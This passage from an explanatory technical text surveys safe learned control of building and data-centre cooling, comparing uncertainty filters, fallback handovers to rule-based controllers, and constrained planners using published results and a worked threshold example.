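A building controller may have 15 minutes to make each decision, so a safety check that takes half a second is fast enough, though it would be too slow for a robot arm. Most buildings also have an ordinary controller that already runs them acceptably, so a planner can hand control to it when the planner's predictions are unreliable.

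### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) described an early example from a real Google data centre in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*. Their planner controlled dozens of air handling units, which cool hot air with cold water, on a large server floor. It had to set each unit's fan speed and water valve opening to keep air temperatures and pressure differences near their targets while using little power and water.

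The learned dynamics model is linear. Let $x_t$ be the temperatures and pressures, $u_t$ the fan and valve settings, and $d_t$ the influences that the planner can't control, namely server load and the temperature of the incoming water. The prediction is

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k u_{t-k} + C d_{t-1}.$$

Each step lasts 30 seconds. The team assumed that a reading depends only on nearby units and that units in the same position within the regular layout behave alike, which left far fewer parameters to learn.

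Training started from a model that predicted no change at all. For three hours, the system moved every fan and valve at random:

$$u \leftarrow \min\big(u_{\max},\ \max(u_{\min},\ u+v)\big), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta).$$

The range from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$ came from historical data, and $\Delta$ limited sudden changes that could wear out the hardware. These limits apply to the settings, not the temperatures, so they protect the servers from overheating only if no combination of settings within the ranges can cause it.

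The planner had no hard temperature limit either. It used gradient descent instead of random sampling to minimise the squared distance of each reading from its target, plus a penalty for fan and valve use. It therefore penalised plans that would overheat the servers but did not rule them out. It also penalised a reading half a degree above its target as much as one half a degree below. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), later research on learned cooling treated safety as a separate constraint, for example by correcting a policy's actions before they reached the plant.

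The model trained on random exploration led to lower power and water use than one trained on a week of records from the existing controllers, even though the records held 56 times as much data. Those controllers had kept the cooled air at a fixed offset from the water temperature, so the records contained little information about a valve's separate effect.

Lazic and colleagues then compared one day of planning with a week under the existing controllers, which used a simple feedback rule for each unit. The table gives a weighted score for power and water use, where lower is better.

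| Incoming water | Server load | Existing controllers | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95 | 106 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 108 | 105 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170 | 131 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 188 | 129 |

The planner's costs were 6% lower, and about 9% lower when it controlled the air temperature at the servers directly. The test lasted only one day, and the existing controllers did better when the load was low and the water was cool. The comparison also excludes the roughly 26% of readings that were not close to their targets, so it gives little evidence of which system was more likely to overheat the servers.

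### Rejecting plans the model is unsure about

A second Google system controlled the cooling of several real data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the system discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again. If the plant still broke a limit, control switched automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary control rules at any time. Energy savings relative to past performance grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao give no figures for violations or handovers.

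CLUE, which An and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a similar rule, and its details are public. Ding, An and colleagues extended it in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024). In a simulated office, they first found that an ensemble trained on nearly four years of data still mispredicted the temperature by more than 2 °C in 2.1% of cases. Between 68% and 89% of these errors directly followed another large error, so a planner couldn't count on the next prediction being better.

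CLUE replaces the ensemble with a Gaussian process, which gives a standard deviation $\sigma$ with every prediction. At each 15-minute step, it works as follows:

1. Sample 1,000 candidate sequences and predict 20 steps of each.
2. Discard every candidate whose first step has $\sigma > \epsilon$.
3. If any candidates remain, combine them with MPPI, using $\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda\sigma_t)$ as the return.
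4. If none remain, let the building's rule-based controller choose the action.

The filter checks only the first step because the planner executes only the first action. Uncertainty at later steps lowers the return slightly, with $\lambda = 0.01$. The comfort limits (20 to 23.5 °C in winter) are also part of the reward, so the planner can choose a plan with some predicted discomfort if it saves enough energy.

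An engineer can specify the largest acceptable prediction error in degrees, and the software searches past data for the value of $\epsilon$ that best separates errors above that limit from those below it. A tolerance of 0.5 °C became $\epsilon = 0.3$ in Pittsburgh but $\epsilon = 1.0$ in Tucson, so $\sigma$ can't be read as an error in degrees. Ding and colleagues set $\epsilon$ with the same seven days of data they used to tune the model. A model's errors tend to be smaller on such data than on new data, which can make the filter too lenient.

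### Two handovers instead of 135 cold minutes

The tests simulated a five-zone, 463-square-metre office in EnergyPlus, with January and July weather from Pittsburgh, Tucson and New York. In all three cities, CLUE had a lower rate of comfort violations than the building's rule-based controller, an ensemble planner trained on 3.4 years of data, and CLUE without its filter and handover. On average, CLUE had 12.07% fewer violations than the model-based baselines. Its energy use was similar to theirs, and slightly higher than without the handover.

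CLUE needed only seven days of data from the building, whereas the ensemble planner needed 50 days to beat the rule-based controller and another 250 to reach its best performance. But CLUE's Gaussian process had already been trained on a year of data from each of several other buildings.

On one simulated winter day, CLUE handed control to the rule-based controller for 26 of 85 steps. Late that afternoon, the version without a handover switched the heating off too early, then heated too little, and left the office outside the comfort range for 135 minutes. Over the same period, CLUE handed over for only two steps and stayed within the range. The handover also kept the office at temperatures that the training data covered, so the model's next predictions were accurate again.

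In Pittsburgh in January, the filter flagged only 68% of the errors above 1 °C. In July it flagged almost all of them, but only about 6% of its warnings were correct. The published rates imply that it flagged only about 4% of the July predictions, so few predictions were wrongly flagged.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a planner makes 1,000 decisions, each time discarding the plans it predicts will break a temperature limit. At each decision, all the candidate plans have about the same uncertainty $\sigma$. The chosen plan breaks the limit anyway in 0.5% of the 600 decisions where $\sigma$ is below 0.5, 4% of the 300 where it is between 0.5 and 1, and 20% of the remaining 100. The planner uses 20% less energy than the rule-based controller, which breaks the limit in 2% of its steps.

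| Threshold $\epsilon$ | Handovers | Energy saved | Missed violations | Violations by the rule-based controller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 1 | 100 | 18% | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 12% | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

With a lower threshold, the planner hands over to the rule-based controller more often, which saves less energy but leaves fewer missed violations. The first reduction loses only two percentage points of savings and avoids 20 missed violations. The next loses six points and avoids 12. The last makes the building less safe overall, because the rule-based controller also causes violations. If only safety mattered, the planner should hand over whenever its violation rate is higher than that controller's.

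Ding and colleagues found the same trade-off between energy and comfort in all three cities when they lowered $\epsilon$ from 1.1 to 0.3. In Pittsburgh, violations fell by about 14% and energy use rose by just under 1%. Frequent handovers may also slow learning, because most new data then come from the rule-based controller, and Lazic and colleagues found such data uninformative.

### A planner without a handover

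The planner in Mottahedi and Pavlak's *Constrained Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has no fallback controller. When too few candidates satisfy the constraints, it uses those that come closest, as RCE does.

Their change to CEM concerns how the model learns. In ordinary CEM, a candidate either is an elite or isn't, so gradient descent can't work out how a small change in the model would affect the final plan. Mottahedi and Pavlak give each candidate a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead. Training can then adjust the model to produce better plans as well as more accurate predictions. The planner computes one membership from reward and one from safety, and mixes them:

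$$m = \alpha\, m_{\text{reward}} + (1-\alpha)\, m_{\text{safety}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, an unsafe plan with a high reward can still have a membership of 0.4, so it influences the search. A strict filter would remove it. (The paper calls $\alpha$ the weight on reward but reports fewer violations as $\alpha$ rises, so one of the two is probably the wrong way round.)

They tested the planner on a large office building simulated in EnergyPlus. They trained it on summer weather from Chicago and then ran it with June weather from Washington. One test limited a standard index of thermal comfort during working hours, and the other also limited the chillers to two on-off cycles per day. The table shows results for one weekday.

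| Controller | Comfort test: energy (kWh) | Comfort test: violations | Chiller test: energy (kWh) | Chiller test: chiller violations | Chiller test: comfort violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default schedule | 31,320 | 0 | 31,320 | 6 | 0 |
| CEM, no constraint | 27,151 | 3 | 27,285 | 8 | 0 |
| Constrained differentiable CEM | 27,429 | 0 | 27,394 | 4 | 0 |
| CPO | 27,109 | 4 | 27,147 | 7 | 2 |

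The constrained planner used about 12% less energy than the default schedule and only 1% more than unconstrained CEM. The violation counts are small and come from a single simulated day, so the ranking is uncertain. An existing controller is a safe fallback only for the limits it satisfies. The default schedule would have been a good fallback for comfort, but it broke the chiller limit more often than the planner did.

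### Trials in real buildings

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller in a working data centre. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut cooling energy use by 14% to 21% without breaking any safety or operational limits. The controller learned from existing records, which avoids risky exploration, but it isn't a sampling planner.

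*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes two field experiments by Luo and colleagues on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. Every five minutes, an agent chose temperature settings and whether to switch equipment on or off. The survey notes that neither experiment was a lasting deployment.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested two planners in an occupied house in Indiana, for a month each in different winters. Both planned 24 hours ahead with a simple thermal model, and neither sampled candidates at random. One kept its model fixed, while the other continued learning. Before this, published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes had lasted 43 days in total.

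| | Ordinary thermostat | Fixed model | Learning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of dissatisfied occupants | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Much of the learning planner's saving came from keeping the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. A fixed rule blocked any thermostat setting below 17 °C, and the heat pump's own controller ran the equipment. These safeguards mattered because the learned model was partly wrong; for example, its parameters implied that sunshine cooled the house.

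Communication and measurement failures interrupted the learning planner five times, for about seven days in all. These failures can also corrupt the data it learns from. If a command never reaches the thermostat but the log records it as executed, the model learns a false effect for that command. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

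Savings from trials like these may not carry over to whole buildings (*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, 2026). NTT Data and Daikin planned to begin another trial in July 2026, of AI cooling that predicts the thermal state of servers (Telecompaper, *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*).

### Why a wrong prediction matters less in a building

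The temperature in a building changes slowly. If the heating in the Indiana house fails at 20 °C indoors and −10 °C outdoors, with no sun or other heat, the fixed thermal model predicts 18 °C indoors after an hour and 17 °C after about 1.6 hours. A planner that decides every 15 minutes could make six more decisions before the house reached 17 °C. The cart on the wet floor, by contrast, hit the shelf about half a second after the first observation that its brakes were weak.

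The limits are also mostly known. A thermometer can check a temperature limit directly, without a learned classifier that might be wrong. Comfort is less clear-cut, since two of the three complaints in the Indiana house came when it was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had set for that time. A robot's joint limits may be known just as exactly, but the robot often has to recognise people and obstacles from camera images.

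Buildings may differ most from robots in their fallback. A building's ordinary controller can take over at almost any temperature, and a late takeover usually causes only some discomfort. A robot arm can often stop and a car can brake if it has room, but a drone can't safely switch off its motors in mid-air. Koller and colleagues formalise the need for a usable fallback by requiring every plan to end in a terminal safe set, where the backup controller still works. A fast robot therefore has to detect unreliable predictions while it can still reach such a set. CLUE's filter checks only the first step, which would often be too late.
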